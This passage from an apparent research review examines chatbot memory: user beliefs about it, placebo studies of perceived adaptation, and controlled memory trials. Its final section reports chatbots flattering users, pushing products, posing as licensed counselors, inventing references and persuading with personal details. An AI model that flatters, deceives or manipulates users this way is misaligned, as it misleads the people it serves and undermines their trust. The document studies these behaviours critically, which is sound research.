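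Real accounts showed few differences by race or gender, apart from obvious ones such as haircuts. Some users got less tailoring than they wanted. ChatGPT suggested Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, and Ethiopian food to only four. A chatbot may store a person's background in memory without using it, but it is likely to use details stated beside the question. *Biased or Personalized?* ran automated tests that stated an invented user's name and age in the request itself, so its results may also differ from what people see in their own accounts.

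These results predate most of the changes to memory. OpenAI had only just introduced dreaming when the study took place, and ChatGPT can now use much more information. Replies may depend more on the user today than they did in 2025, but we would need a new field study to find out.

### The beliefs against the facts

These documents and audits largely settle whether the eight beliefs from the interviews are correct. The verdicts below apply to a personal ChatGPT account in late 2026. Other products can differ. Claude, for example, treats health details differently.

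| Belief | Verdict | Settings and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot forgets everything when a chat ends. | False by default | Later chats start afresh if memory is off. A temporary chat leaves nothing for them to use, but OpenAI may keep it for up to 30 days. |
| The chatbot never forgets anything. | Partly true | With memory on, ChatGPT uses a changing selection of details. The full chats stay in the user's history until she deletes them, so an old detail can come back. |
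| The chatbot picks out points and keeps notes on them. | True | This applies when memory is on. The notes can include inferences, and the memory page may leave out many of them. |
| Everyone's chats train one model. | Partly true | OpenAI may train on a user's chats if "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business or education workspaces. |
| The company uses messages only to learn which answers people like. | False | With the same setting on, the text of chats and remembered information may become training material. |
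| The user has a private model that improves with use. | False | No setting creates one. With memory on, replies may improve in a way that feels the same to the user. |
| The chatbot is getting to know the user as a person would. | Partly true | With memory on, the product gathers and updates information about her. The model itself does not change, and the product may store its own suggestions as facts about her. |
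| The company keeps a copy whatever the user deletes. | Partly true | OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days. A fact also survives if it remains in another chat, note, file or linked account, and deletion does not reverse past training. |

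## Experiments on believing that a system adapts

Researchers borrow the placebo from medicine to measure the effects of believing that a system adapts. They tell people that a system adapts to them when it does not, then measure how they feel, how well they perform and how much they trust the system. If a fault had switched off Maya's memory setting months ago and she still felt that her chatbot knew her, an audit could show that she was wrong, but not how much of the feeling came from believing that it adapted to her.

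Telling people that something is tailored to them can change how they judge it, even when it isn't. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* describes a 1949 study by the psychologist Forer, in which people rated generic personality statements as highly accurate when they believed the statements were specifically about them.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, point out that comparing a sham system with a plain one measures the effect of the belief, while comparing a working system with a sham measures the effect of the feature itself. They searched a large library of computing research and found only four studies that had made the second comparison. Many favorable user ratings of "adaptive" software may therefore partly reflect users being told that it adapts.

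### Games without the promised feature

Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, recruited 21 students with little or no experience of the survival game *Don't Starve*. Each student played two 20-minute sessions. The researchers said that an adaptive AI would match the game world to the player's skill in one session, but the game was the same in both. They kept the description vague so that players could imagine the details.

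On a standard questionnaire about immersion, the students averaged 119.9 for the "adaptive" session and 111.9 for the other. The label accounted for about 28% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between players (partial eta squared = 0.283). In the "adaptive" session, the students felt more absorbed and more cut off from the real world. They did not find the game significantly more challenging, although the supposed feature was meant to provide a better-matched challenge.

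Each student knew which session was meant to be special and may have answered accordingly. A second study compared separate groups of players and also supported the idea that the description increases immersion.

Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, then built two games that could adjust their difficulty, and separately varied whether the games adapted and what players were told. Players who were told that a game adapted felt more immersed whether or not it did. Real adaptation also increased immersion, and knowing about it did not reduce this benefit. The effect of being told that a game adapted lasted through longer sessions.

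If chatbots work the same way, telling Maya that her chatbot remembers her would make it feel more personal even with memory off, and real memory would make it feel more personal still. This is a guess, because a game player wants to be absorbed and loses little if the adaptation is imaginary, while Maya may act on a reply about antibiotics.

Kosch and colleagues describe a social media experiment in which Vaccaro and colleagues gave people buttons that supposedly adjusted their feed but did nothing. The buttons still increased people's sense of control and their trust in the system.

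### Puzzles, letters and a computer mouse

Kosch and colleagues tested whether a sham could also improve performance. They recruited 369 people online and analyzed data from the 255 who understood the instructions and made a serious attempt. Everyone unscrambled the same 20 words. One group expected no help. Another was told that the software would make the puzzles easier or harder depending on their mistakes, and a third that an AI would adjust the difficulty by reading their heart rate and emotions through the webcam.

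The mistakes group expected to do better than the group that expected no help, and also rated their performance higher afterward. Both effects were fairly small (r = 0.24 and 0.17, where 0 means no difference). The webcam group's ratings did not differ reliably from those of the group that expected no help. All three groups solved between 68% and 71% of the puzzles.

The mistakes group could have noticed that the claim was false, because wrong answers did not bring easier puzzles. But they agreed more strongly that the puzzles had adapted well than the no-help group did (4.3 against 3.5 out of 7). Kosch and colleagues suggest that participants took an easy puzzle that happened to follow a mistake as confirmation and overlooked the other puzzles. A chatbot user could make the same error by crediting the chatbot's memory for every apt reply and ignoring the generic ones.

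In a second experiment, 75 people each tried 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about three more with the AI (24.4 against 21.1). Afterward they still rated their performance with it as better (r = 0.45), although they had solved 61% of the puzzles both times.

People who expected a bigger improvement from the AI tended to improve more with it (r = 0.28), which Kosch and colleagues treat as partial support for an effect on performance. But half of the participants used the AI second, after doing 40 puzzles, so practice could have raised both their expectations and their scores.

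Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, did find a tiny difference in performance. In the lab, 64 people had to identify a letter that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. About half of them read that an AI had improved earlier users' performance, and the rest read that it had worsened performance and raised stress. Everyone wore electrodes and did the task with a nonexistent AI that was supposedly active in some trials and inactive in others.

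Both groups expected to do better with the AI on, and they did. They answered in 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and got 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. The seven-millisecond gain (d = 0.12, or about an eighth of a standard deviation) was less than a third of the gain from practice between the first and second halves of the session. The negative description did not reliably change these results.

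The improvement may not have been a placebo effect. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterward that they had fully believed in the AI, and the improvement did not depend on belief. The word "active" on the screen may instead have made people more alert.

An online follow-up with 90 people tested the negative description again. Even those who had to show that they understood it expected to be faster with the AI, although they no longer expected more correct answers. People seem to start with a favorable view of AI that one discouraging paragraph only partly changes.

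In von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, 28 students used an ordinary computer mouse, which the researchers sometimes presented as AI-assisted. The students expected to do better with the "AI" mouse, but their pointing did not improve and they found the mouse no easier to use. The sample was large enough to detect only medium or larger effects, so the study could have missed an effect as small as Kloft's.

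Across these experiments, a description changes expectations far more reliably than it changes performance. People's judgments after use fall somewhere between the two.

### One chatbot, several descriptions

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on modern language models. They assigned 162 people to one of six OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. An introductory page described the model either accurately or as stronger or weaker than it was. Participants then used it to produce an image, a job application message and some humorous acronyms.

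Before using the model, people given a description that oversold it rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for people given one that undersold it (d = 0.66). Using the model narrowed the gap but did not close it. The quality of the work depended on the actual model, not the description.

The description did change how people worked. On the acronym task, people whose model was oversold sent more and shorter messages, and the acronyms they submitted were about twice as similar to the model's wording (0.32 against 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). This similarity is a more direct measure of reliance than a rating. Someone who thinks highly of a chatbot may edit its output less, even when that output is no better.

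But these descriptions concerned the chatbot's ability, not whether it adapts. A direct test would give two groups identical chatbot replies and tell only one group that the replies drew on what the chatbot had learned about the people in it. No such experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. The game studies suggest that being told this would make replies feel more personal, but nobody has shown how much, or whether people would then confide more or check the replies less.

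Some studies have instead tested personalization that is real but hard to notice. In *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026), people rated activities adapted to their situation as no more personalized than a control version (3.39 against 3.40). Participants in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) could not tell whether they had a personalized chatbot or a standard one. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of real memory, ratings of the chatbot's competence rose over time just as much without personalization. If people often miss the feature, what a company tells them about it may matter more.

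*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on describing a chatbot's motives to users. Before 310 people talked to a chatbot about mental health, the researchers described it to them as caring, as manipulative or as having no motives. People who saw the chatbot as caring also found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Most people who read the caring description accepted it, but fewer than half of those who read that the chatbot was manipulative came to see it that way.

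The differences were larger with a language model than with a simpler, rule-based chatbot. The researchers also saw signs of a feedback loop, in which people's expectations shaped the conversation, which then confirmed those expectations. This resembles the amplification that Dohnány and colleagues later simulated. But people who are inclined to trust a chatbot may also be quicker to see it as caring, so the description may not account for all of the difference in trust.

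Accurate information about motives can also lower trust. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who saw a manipulative chatbot's tactics exposed rated it as less ethical (d = -0.85), less reliable (d = -0.78) and, to a lesser degree, less able (d = -0.52). A change in trust may not change behavior, though. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels on a flattering chatbot changed how people saw it without reducing its effect on them.

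An explanation may raise trust even if it gives no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested a prototype that recommended meals. Thirty people received either no explanation for its recommendations, a real one, or one that gave no information. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but with only roughly ten people per group, the study cannot establish that the two were equal. A chatbot's "based on what I know about you" might have the same effect, but that is a guess.

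### Learning that users thought they saw

In the placebo experiments, the researchers gave participants the false belief, but people can also form one themselves over weeks of ordinary conversation. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted with a companion called Day for about a month. The researchers instructed Day either to keep probing a topic (the "vertical" strategy) or to act bored and change the subject (the "horizontal" strategy). They switched strategies on fixed dates, regardless of what participants said or did.

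Sixteen of the 22 participants said Day adjusted to their feedback. One thought it had learned that they didn't want to go deeper, but they were using the horizontal version, which never went deeper with anyone. In the final interview, the researchers showed participants the strategies and the profile and goals that Day's software had written for each of them. Eleven then looked more critically at moments when Day had seemed to learn. Three laughed at themselves for having changed their behavior to try to influence Day.

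Sixteen participants still believed after this that Day was adapting to them, and they were partly right. Before every session, software reread each person's whole chat history, then updated their profile and picked out relevant memories. Day also matched people's tone. Participants were wrong about particular moments, but they couldn't tell from the conversation alone when Day was really adapting.

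Thirteen participants said they became more confident and forthcoming when Day remembered details. Day's memory was real, so the study can't show whether merely believing that it remembered would have the same effect.

*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion of the same name that estimated users' emotions from what they wrote or said about their day. Nineteen people used it for two weeks and rated their own feelings in each of 1,093 sessions, which let the researchers check whether users' impressions of its learning were accurate. At the end, users gave it an average of 5.37 out of 7 for learning over time, but its error in judging how good or bad they felt had not fallen significantly (p = 0.087).

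PAIR may still have learned something. The estimate was a slight improvement, but the study was too small to tell whether it was real. PAIR also carried a summary of up to 150 words from one session to the next, and users liked it when the companion recalled something relevant. Users never saw its numerical estimates, so they were probably judging whether it remembered their lives. That is a reasonable meaning of "learning", but it is little evidence that PAIR read their moods any better.

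Users changed too, typing about 4% fewer characters per turn each day, and nine described adapting their wording or approach. One, P12, could not tell whether the system had improved or she had become better at using it. Some wrote less because they had learned what PAIR needed, and at least one because its advice had become repetitive. Shorter messages save effort if the system remembers the background, but 12 of the 19 users reported that it forgot things. P10 had to "list it all over again" after a conversation earlier the same day.

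### When the theory is accurate

Placebo experiments show the effects of false beliefs about a system. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) examined the benefits of accurate ones, using a music recommender that let listeners correct its choices. Sixty-two people used it for several days, some after a short lesson on how it chose songs. Participants quickly formed a sound understanding of how it worked. Those whose understanding improved most were significantly more likely to get it to play what they wanted.

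Keen listeners may learn more about the system and put more effort into their corrections, so understanding may not fully explain the result. Still, it makes sense that understanding would help, because someone who knows which feedback a system uses can give it that kind. An accurate theory helped these listeners control what they heard, rather than just feel more in control, as a sham can make people feel about a feed.

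How well this carries over to chatbots is uncertain. A short lesson could cover the recommender's rules, but nobody can teach Maya exactly which remarks ChatGPT will keep. She could still learn that it stores information about her separately from the model, which would give her a reason to correct an outdated entry there instead of patiently "training" the chatbot.

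## Trials of chatbots that do remember the user

Some trials test real memory, unlike the sham experiments. Researchers give some people a chatbot that remembers them and others one that doesn't, then compare how close people feel to it, how much they rely on it and how much they confide in it. The two largest trials found smaller effects than expected from the interviews. Memory mattered more in a small study where people had tasks to complete.

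### Five days of relationship advice

Researchers at Google DeepMind released the most thorough of these trials, *Tailored to you*, in September 2026. Google has a commercial interest in the results because Gemini has memory, but the researchers registered their main questions before they began. They recruited people through Prolific, a site for research participants, and paid them $20 an hour. Of the 1,107 who completed the first session, 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

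For five days in a row, each person spent 15 to 20 minutes talking to a chatbot about their relationships, with a set topic each day. On the first day people described what they value in a healthy relationship, on the third they discussed someone who drains their energy, and on the last they planned a difficult conversation.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In the control group, the chatbot started afresh each day. In the memory group, software summarized each conversation, merged the summary with the earlier ones and added the result to the chatbot's context the next day. In the survey group, the chatbot started with a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire about their work, personality, politics, hobbies and recent life events. The other two groups filled in the same questionnaire, but their chatbots did not receive the answers.

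The researchers did not tell participants which group they were in, and they instructed both personalized chatbots to be discreet. For example, a chatbot that knew someone liked quiet places should recommend the library as a quiet spot without mentioning the preference. The chatbots were never to say that they had a summary or a survey. Consumer products can be more open. In OpenAI's Singapore example, ChatGPT commented on how strict the user's need for air conditioning was.

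After each session, participants rated the chatbot's competence, usefulness and appropriateness and the depth of the conversation, and said whether they would act on its advice. They showed how close they felt to the chatbot by choosing one of seven pictures in which two circles, one for the self and one for the AI, overlap to different degrees.

On the last day, the researchers tested over-reliance by asking participants to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip, with a bonus promised for each use that was physically possible. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions. Half were possible, such as marking a page in a book, and the researchers counted the other half as impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. They measured over-reliance by the number of impossible suggestions each person copied. A few of the uses counted as impossible are debatable, since people do pick locks with paperclips.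 The suggestions were also the same for everyone and had nothing to do with relationships, so the task shows only whether a week with a personalized chatbot makes people less critical of AI in general.

A trial with this many measures will produce some false alarms. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if memory had no effect. If memory has no effect on any of 20 comparisons and researchers accept every p-value below 0.05, they should expect about one "significant" result. The DeepMind researchers had registered five questions, on closeness, over-reliance, self-disclosure, comfort with asking for advice, and regret. For these they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results. It ranks the p-values and compares each with its own threshold, which with 20 tests runs from 0.0025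 for the smallest to 0.05 for the largest. The researchers did not correct their other findings, which they call exploratory, so those are best treated as leads for further study.

### What memory did and didn't change

Compared with the control group, the memory group agreed more strongly that the chatbot seemed to know them well and that its replies felt personal (d = 0.67), and the survey group agreed even more strongly (d = 0.79).

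Participants in the memory group felt no closer to the chatbot than those in the other groups. On the seven-step scale, closeness averaged 4.18 in the memory group, 4.22 in the survey group and 4.16 in the control group, and it rose by about 0.15 a day in all three. Ratings of usefulness and competence also rose equally in all three groups. Spending time with the chatbot seems to have mattered more than whether it remembered anything, but this is uncertain because every group used a chatbot, and people who commit to a five-day study may warm to the chatbot for other reasons.

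On the paperclip task, the memory group accepted on average 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group, a difference well within chance. In an exploratory analysis, they accepted 0.48 more possible suggestions (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). Accepting a good suggestion isn't over-reliance, so memory may have made people more willing to accept help without making them less careful. However, the margin of error on the first difference includes an increase as large as the second, so memory may instead have made people slightly more willing to copy any suggestion.

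The results on self-disclosure depended on how the researchers measured it. The groups rated the depth of their conversations similarly and gave similar answers to a final questionnaire about sharing things like their deepest feelings. The researchers also had a language model count the facts, feelings, opinions and experiences that people revealed in their messages. The count rose by about 0.16 a day in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group (p = 0.011, also exploratory). Over the week, the memory group averaged 3.34 disclosures per chat against 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for comparing three groups (p = 0.052).

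When the chatbot had memory, the extra details users shared were mostly opinions and personal experiences. A chatbot that knows about yesterday's quarrel may lead people to report what happened next, so they could reveal more without feeling more open. The researchers did not analyze how sensitive the extra details were. A company that stores conversations would hold these details whether or not users noticed sharing them.

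Neither kind of personalization significantly changed how creepy the chatbot seemed or how much people regretted what they had shared. According to one figure caption in the paper, memory reduces creepiness and a survey profile may increase regret, but the reported tests support neither claim (p = 0.15 for creepiness and a corrected p = 0.29 for regret). Controlling for how often people used other chatbots lowered the p-value for creepiness to 0.098, which is still not significant.

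This seems to conflict with the interviews, in which many ChatGPT users were unpleasantly surprised by what it remembered. But those users had learned what ChatGPT had stored about them, while participants in this trial were not shown what the chatbot had stored, and it had been instructed to be discreet. The researchers had also excluded people who left unusually many questions blank in the first questionnaire, which may have removed some of the most guarded.

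### Less willing to take advice from the first day

After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points out of 7 in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. The paper's discussion suggests that people resist a chatbot that seems to know them before they know it. That could explain the result in the survey group, but not in the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day.

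A footnote offers a better explanation. Both personalized chatbots had long instructions on how to personalize, and the control chatbot did not. For instance, the instructions told the chatbots to give very few generic replies and to try to match the user's tone. These instructions may have changed the advice even when the chatbot had no personal information to use.

The same problem affects every comparison with the control group, because the groups' chatbots differed in their instructions as well as in the personal information they had. A fourth group, with the instructions but no personal information, would have separated the two effects. The gap in willingness to take advice narrowed over the week in the survey group, but the memory group did not reliably catch up.

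Only one difference between the groups remained significant after correction for the registered questions. At the end of the study, the survey group was more comfortable than the control group with asking an expert, such as a therapist, for advice (by 0.30 points out of 7, corrected p = 0.03). According to the researchers, comfort with asking people for advice fell in the control and memory groups and held steady in the survey group. They suggest that a chatbot working from a profile feels like a machine, while one that continues yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and can more easily take a friend's place. This explanation doesn't fit the control group, whose comfort also fell even though its chatbot remembered nothing.

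The trial may also have missed a small effect of memory on closeness. The researchers planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but ended with about 330.

### A month with and without memory

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half got a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations and was told to use them. The others got one that started afresh each time.

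This trial was mainly about warmth, and memory was a side question. The researchers made five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to one that behaved like an eager friend. To do this they used a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to a model's internal calculations that pushes its replies in a chosen direction. They also assigned people to talk about either their personal lives or British politics. Because they assigned memory, warmth and topic independently, they could compare the effects of each.

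People whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 for people whose chatbot did not. But memory made no difference to how likable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or to their emotional and social health after a month.

The correct answer for the group at 33.0 was zero. A warm manner seems to have contributed to this impression. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warmer versions seemed 13.2 points more personalized than the colder ones, so Maya's feeling that her chatbot knows her could come partly from its tone.

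Memory did change how people saw the chatbot. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, participants whose chatbot had memory placed it about 3 points closer to "friend", although the average participant still saw it as a tool. They also rated AI assistants in general as seeming more conscious, by 4.5 points. Warmth had much larger effects, at 14.5 points toward "friend" and 11 points on seeming conscious. Most participants still did not believe that AI is conscious.

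The shift toward "friend" is small, but memory may make people slightly more likely to believe that the chatbot is getting to know them as a person would, without making them like it more. Kirk and colleagues describe the effects of memory as mostly null.

### Feeling remembered

Studies without a comparison group tend to have more favorable results. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), for example, 24 students had a five-minute conversation with a voice agent on each of ten days. The agent retrieved fragments of earlier conversations and opened each session by referring to the last one.

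When students felt more remembered than usual in one session, they were more comfortable sharing things in the next (p = 0.001), and that comfort was associated with greater enjoyment. This matches the memory group's rising disclosures in the DeepMind trial. But students' sense of being remembered also depended on how much they had enjoyed the previous session and how familiar the agent had seemed. The agent had more to remember each day, yet on average students felt no more remembered on the tenth day than on the first. The questionnaire also combined "remembers past conversations" with "understands me", so its memory score partly measured rapport.

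One student told the researchers that the agent had forgotten the name of their cat and asked the same questions again. From then on, the student treated the sessions as "speaking practice" instead of trying to build a relationship. The lapse, which might be trivial in a tool, changed the student's theory of what the agent was.

In the two-week study of the companion PAIR, Quan and colleagues found that people rated its guided conversations as more helpful over time. The researchers link its memory to a sense of personalization. Memory may not explain the rising ratings, though, because participants in the DeepMind trial also found a chatbot without any memory more useful each day.

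### When remembering saves work

Participants in the DeepMind trial rarely needed the chatbot to remember anything, since each day brought a new topic. Someone who wants the same things every time has more to gain from memory. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 university volunteers, mostly with backgrounds in computer science or electrical engineering. Each person solved problems in series of three sessions, with and without an agent that took notes on their preferences after every session. Some series were all coding, while others mixed writing, math and coding.

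The researchers assigned the participants' preferences. In the coding sessions, for instance, the agent had to start with pseudocode (a plain outline of the program) and name variables in a particular style. Participants had to correct the agent whenever it ignored a preference. After each session they rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that it would remember their preferences and keep improving.

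| Average confidence (1 to 5) | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 2.74 | 3.79 | 3.74 |
| Coding, without memory | 3.05 | 1.79 | 1.53 |
| Mixed tasks, with memory | 3.00 | 3.37 | 4.21 |
| Mixed tasks, without memory | 2.74 | 2.11 | 1.37 |

These are very large differences for so short a study, and satisfaction followed a similar pattern. Confidence in the forgetful agent fell more than confidence in the other rose. A score of 1 meant "I expect to always repeat myself", so the ratings mainly show that people could tell which agent remembered. This is the calibrated trust Gulati and Oliver describe, but only in the agent's memory. The ratings don't show whether people would be more likely to believe the agent that remembered when its answer was wrong.

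Memory also saved effort. By the third coding session, conversations averaged about 6 turns with memory and 10 without. But participants found that the agent followed their preferences better when they restated them than when they relied on its notes, so Maya has good reason to type in her allergy again.

The study's design favored finding a benefit. It gave people fixed preferences, told them to enforce them, and asked them after each session how well the agent had remembered. The paper's main experiments, with simulated users, had a similar bias, because a simulated user could make progress only when the agent's replies fit its preferences. Real preferences are often vaguer and depend on the occasion.

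*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested memory on people's own questions. Its 87 paid participants used their ChatGPT accounts to assemble a profile and a list of recent questions, and added events from the past month. A model then answered each question twice, once with relevant memories and once without, and participants chose the answer they would rather receive. When the researchers told the model to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of cases and the one without in 41.9%, and rated the two about the same in the rest. When the researchers told it to personalize whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

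The results also depended on the model. People preferred the answers with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the answers without it by almost two to one. The study left out questions that depended on an earlier conversation, where memory is likely to help most. It also showed people only the pairs in which memory had made a substantial difference, whereas in everyday use memory may often change very little.

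Automated judges chose the personalized answers much more often than the participants did. A company that relies on such judges to test its memory feature could therefore overestimate how much users like the feature.

### Why the studies disagree

The type of task explains much of the difference in results. A chatbot that remembers a person's coding style saves them from typing it again, and the benefit is obvious within an hour. Advice about a difficult conversation can be good or bad whether or not the chatbot remembers what the person said before. Even in the study of people's own questions, with ordinary instructions, about as many people wanted memory as didn't. Strong reactions in both directions can average out to near zero. Interviews are more likely to reveal those reactions because interviewers ask people to describe their most striking moments.

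It is less clear whether length of use matters. The study with the largest effects took about an hour and a half per person, and in the month-long trial people settled within the first week on how far they saw the chatbot as a friend or a tool. In the DeepMind trial, however, the number of personal details was still growing faster with memory than without it as the days went on. Nobody has run a controlled trial as long as Maya's year with one chatbot, and a product can gather far more in a year than in four weeks of short chats.

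Results also depend on what researchers measure. The DeepMind researchers found that memory affected self-disclosure when they counted the details people shared, but their questionnaires showed no such effect. Without the questionnaires, though, they might have concluded that people felt more intimate with a chatbot that remembered them. Most of the other evidence on closeness and trust consists of ratings, which may miss changes in what people type.

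Participants in the large trials earned money for coming back, which probably hid any effect of memory on whether people return on their own. The Tulane students who kept paying for ChatGPT because it "just knows me" were describing this effect. Memory could leave every rating unchanged and still make it harder to switch to another chatbot.

Finally, people came to these trials with beliefs about chatbots that the researchers did not measure. Participants in the DeepMind trial reported how often they used chatbots and which uses they considered acceptable, but they were not asked whether they expected a chatbot to remember them. Someone who thinks that chatbots never forget would find the control version strange, while someone who expects a fresh start every day would find the memory version strange. By 2026 the major products had memory on by default, so the forgetful control chatbot may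 have been the one that violated expectations.

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), whether people checked a chatbot's answers depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, and less on the answer itself. The 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. They could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked regardless of the question, while others trusted the chatbot. If reliance is that much a matter of habit, five days of using a chatbot with or without memory may be too short to change it.

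## Evidence on manipulation by a chatbot that knows the user

People who trust a chatbot out of habit may be slow to notice when it steers them. A chatbot that remembers Maya could use her details to make its arguments more persuasive, or tell her what she wants to hear. The company behind it could also make money from what it has stored, for example by choosing ads for her. People who dislike what a chatbot might infer about them, as several interviewees did, may have any of these worries, but the evidence for each is very different.

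### How users explain flattery

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied what users make of manipulative chatbot replies. It borrows the term "dark pattern" from web design, where it means a trick, such as a hidden opt-out, that leads people into choices they would not otherwise make. In a chatbot the trick is in the wording, and the paper counts it as a dark pattern whether or not anyone intended it. The researchers drew up eleven patterns from earlier research and 482 reported incidents, then wrote a short scene for each with one manipulative and one neutral reply. They showed the scenes to 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, without telling them that one reply in each pair was meant to manipulate.

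Participants recognized selling more often than flattery. In one scene, a user asked which color of light helps with sleep, and the chatbot added a list of products with prices. Thirty-one of the 34 participants found this manipulative. Only 17 noticed anything wrong when the chatbot flattered a user by guessing that their IQ was in the top 1% or 2%. One participant who knew little about AI said she would "immediately assume that the AI is right". Others recognized the flattery and liked it anyway, including P16, who described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

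In another scene, the chatbot drew conclusions about the user from details given earlier in the conversation. One participant (P9) felt it knew "too much detail". But eight of the 29 participants who recognized this reply as manipulative still preferred it to the neutral one.

Some participants thought the system was trying to persuade them with such replies, while others said it only predicts text and so has no motives. Some accepted that it has no inner life but described its replies as though it cared about them or could be disappointed. Shi and colleagues call these explanations folk theories and argue that they shape whom people blame. Participants who thought the replies were designed deliberately tended to blame the company, and P15 thought it had done this on purpose. Those who attributed the replies to a quirk of the software blamed the model. In the flattery scene, six participants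 blamed the user, and P25 said that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

Blame also varied with the type of manipulation. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counselor, 22 participants blamed the company and eight blamed the model. When it invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 blamed the company. The link between theory and blame is the researchers' interpretation of the interviews, and people may also decide what to blame first and then find a theory that fits.

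Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of replies, and Dohnány and colleagues point out that raters, like everyone else, tend to favor replies that support what they already believe. A model can therefore become flattering without anyone at the company asking for it. Neither "it wants to please me" nor "it only predicts text" fully explains this flattery. The participants who blamed the company had a point, even if they were wrong about its motives, because the company chose the training method and can change it.

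### Whether personal details make a chatbot more persuasive

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had early versions of ChatGPT write messages for particular kinds of people, such as an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". In seven experiments with 1,788 people, they tested 33 effects of matching a message to a person's personality, values or politics. Thirty were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. For example, extraverts tended to prefer the ads written for extraverts, with a standardized effect of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.29 in a larger repeat.

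Most of these experiments compared messages written for different types of people, so a matched message may have done well partly because the alternative suited the reader badly. The last experiment was a better test because it compared tailored ads with generic ones. The researchers already knew the personalities of its 297 participants. Those who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome rated it as more effective (a standardized effect of 0.31) and said they would spend $117 more on the trip. For sneakers, tailoring made no reliable difference. Participants did not have to spend money. In a preregistered experiment with 320 people, matching improved ratings but did not increase the amount people said they would pay.

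In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Compared with people who debated a human without this information, those who debated GPT-4 with it had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward. GPT-4 without the information was not reliably more persuasive than human opponents, and humans with the information were no more persuasive than those without it.

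The study became well known as evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive. It originally reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the details (p = 0.04). Salvi and colleagues withdrew that result in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected odds of persuasion were 48.7% higher with the details, but the margin of error runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (p = 0.07). GPT-4 with personal details still did better than human debaters, but the study does not establish that the details were the reason.

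*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study and could detect smaller effects. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade people of a particular position, and the researchers compared people's agreement afterward, on a 100-point scale, with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers then measured how much various changes added to it.

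| What the researchers varied | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies, with openly available models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing. They gave the model the user's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations labeled with personal data, and used such data to pick the best reply from several candidates. None of these added more than one point. The confidence interval for the effect of personalization (0.22 to 0.64) excludes zero, but the effect was only about a twentieth of the total.

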